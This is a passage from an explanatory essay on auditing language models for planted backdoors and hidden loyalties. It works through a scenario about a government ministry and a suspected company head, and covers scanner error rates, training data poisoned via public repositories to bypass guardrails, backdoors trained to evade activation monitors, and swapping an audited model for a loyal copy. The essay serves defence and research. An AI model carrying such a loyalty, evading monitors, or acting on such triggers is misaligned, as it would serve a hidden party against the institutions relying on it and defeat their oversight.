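A different kind of backdoor could have a very different rate. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test did not run the full scanner, which uses many sampling settings, but it suggests that a trigger defined by topic and tone leaks far less than a fixed phrase does.

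Nobody knows how many models in use have backdoors. In one 2025 case reported by Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1 and let users get around the model's safety guardrails. The right starting probability of a backdoor also depends on the circumstances. If the ministry's supplier had close ties to Karsten and the auditor put the chance of a backdoor at one in ten, an alarm from the scanner in the table would be right 91% of the time.

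A clean result changes the odds of a backdoor as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a backdoored model passes) / (chance that a clean model passes)

With the scanner's figures, the fraction is 0.122 / 0.99, or about one eighth. This applies only to the kind of backdoor those figures are based on. Suppose the auditor starts with a 1% probability of a fixed backdoor and a 1% probability of a loyalty that the scanner can't detect, meaning that it flags models with that loyalty no more often than clean ones.

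| | Before the scan | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed backdoor | 1% | 0.12% |
| Loyalty the scanner can't recognise | 1% | 1.01% |
| Neither | 98% | 98.87% |

The auditor should be much less worried about a fixed backdoor, but no less worried about a loyalty. Running more scanners helps only to the extent that they fail on different models. Two scanners that each miss 12% of backdoors would together miss about 1.5% if their failures were unrelated, but still 12% if both missed the same models. Detectors that all rely on traces of narrow training could easily miss the same models.

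### Attackers who know the test

All these rates are for cases where the attacker didn't prepare for the test. Researchers have trained models that evade activation monitors, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe may not keep the signature the probe detects.

Anyone can read the published papers, but a developer could keep private which tests it runs and what prompts and thresholds it uses. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this secrecy for data filters, and suggest dividing the work so that no insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this lowers productivity and gives power to the few people who do understand it. Secrecy protects least against the head of the company, who is the suspect in Forethought's coup scenario and can ask how the tests work. The ministry can hardly rely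 on a clean result from a test that nobody outside the company may examine.

Acting last gives the defender a more solid advantage. Forethought suggests that after the attacker's final change, the defender could train several known passwords into the model and then train them out, hoping to remove the attacker's unknown password too. In Iwahana and colleagues' experiments, a similar procedure worked well when the known and unknown backdoors had the same effect, but barely worked when they didn't. Forethought also suggests a master password that overrides all others, which the developer would include in every conversation. An auditor can also store a model and test it again when better methods appear, though by then the model may have been comparing tenders for years. If a company keeps updating its model, each update gives an attacker a new opportunity, so the defender has to repeat the final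 step each time.

Defenders can also practise on copies of likely attacks. Forethought proposes contests in which one team plants loyalties and another looks for them. The defenders' methods stay fixed while the attackers get increasing help, such as extra poisoned data, practice against the actual tests or access to the partly trained model. Once an attack succeeds, it stays fixed while the defenders improve their methods. Such a contest would measure how well detection works against people trying to avoid it. An 88% success rate on cooperative models doesn't measure this. The contest's results would still apply only to attacks that the attacking team thought of.

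### What inspection can't replace

Forethought distinguishes three situations, according to how well a developer protects its training and its deployed models.

| What the developer does | Easiest route for an attacker | Role of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Audits the model, prevents swaps and keeps tamper-proof records of all training data | Poisoned data that looks harmless | Works together with the records |
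| Audits the model and prevents swaps | Untracked poisoned data that produces a loyalty the audit misses | Main barrier |
| Audits the model only | Replacing the audited model with a loyal one | No help against the replacement |

In January 2026 Forethought suspected that the leading AI companies were in the last situation. An attacker there doesn't need to hide anything from the auditors. Karsten's accomplice could fine-tune a loyal copy and deploy it after the honest version had passed the audit. Forethought therefore treats this as a problem for security staff and would give it only about 5% of new research effort. About 55% would go to the situation where developers audit without data records, and 40% to the one where they have them.

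Preventing swaps mostly requires conventional security. Banerjee and Aarne recommend having several people approve each deployment and regularly checking the hash of the model in use, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. A matching hash shows that the ministry is using the file the auditors examined, but not that the file is free of loyalties. The check should also cover the system prompt, since someone could add Karsten's password to it without changing the weights.

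If the developer prevents swaps but has no data records, it must rely on the audit to find a loyalty without evidence of where it came from. Forethought expects that this will ultimately be insufficient and regards it as a temporary arrangement.

Data records make the auditor's work easier. If a test suggests that the model favours Karsten, the auditor can search the records for documents about Karsten, which is much easier than looking for any poisoned document. The developer can then retrain without the suspicious material. Records also show who supplied each document and who changed it.

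Filtering alone won't keep out every poisoned document. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents lets one in 1,000 through, so an attacker who plants 250,000 can expect about 250 to get past it. Banerjee and Aarne also note that the data in the Phantom Transfer experiment evaded defenders who knew exactly what the attack was promoting. In such a case, the effect on the finished model may be easier to find than anything in the data, so inspecting the model is still necessary even with complete records.

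Data records also don't cover everything that shapes a model. Someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant the white-box backdoors in the 2022 theorems without poisoning any data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and require proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. This could work when the supplier provides only computing power, but they see no easy solution when the supplier also designs the training. Requiring such proof isn't yet practical for the largest models. Banerjee and Aarne note that training runs are hard to check by rerunning because they normally don't repeat exactly, and that storing every intermediate step would take an enormous amount of space.

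They therefore also recommend assuming that a deployed model may be compromised, and restricting and monitoring what it can do. The ministry could let its model draft tender comparisons but leave the scoring to officials who have read the bids. This would limit the damage from a loyalty to Karsten even if every inspection had missed it.
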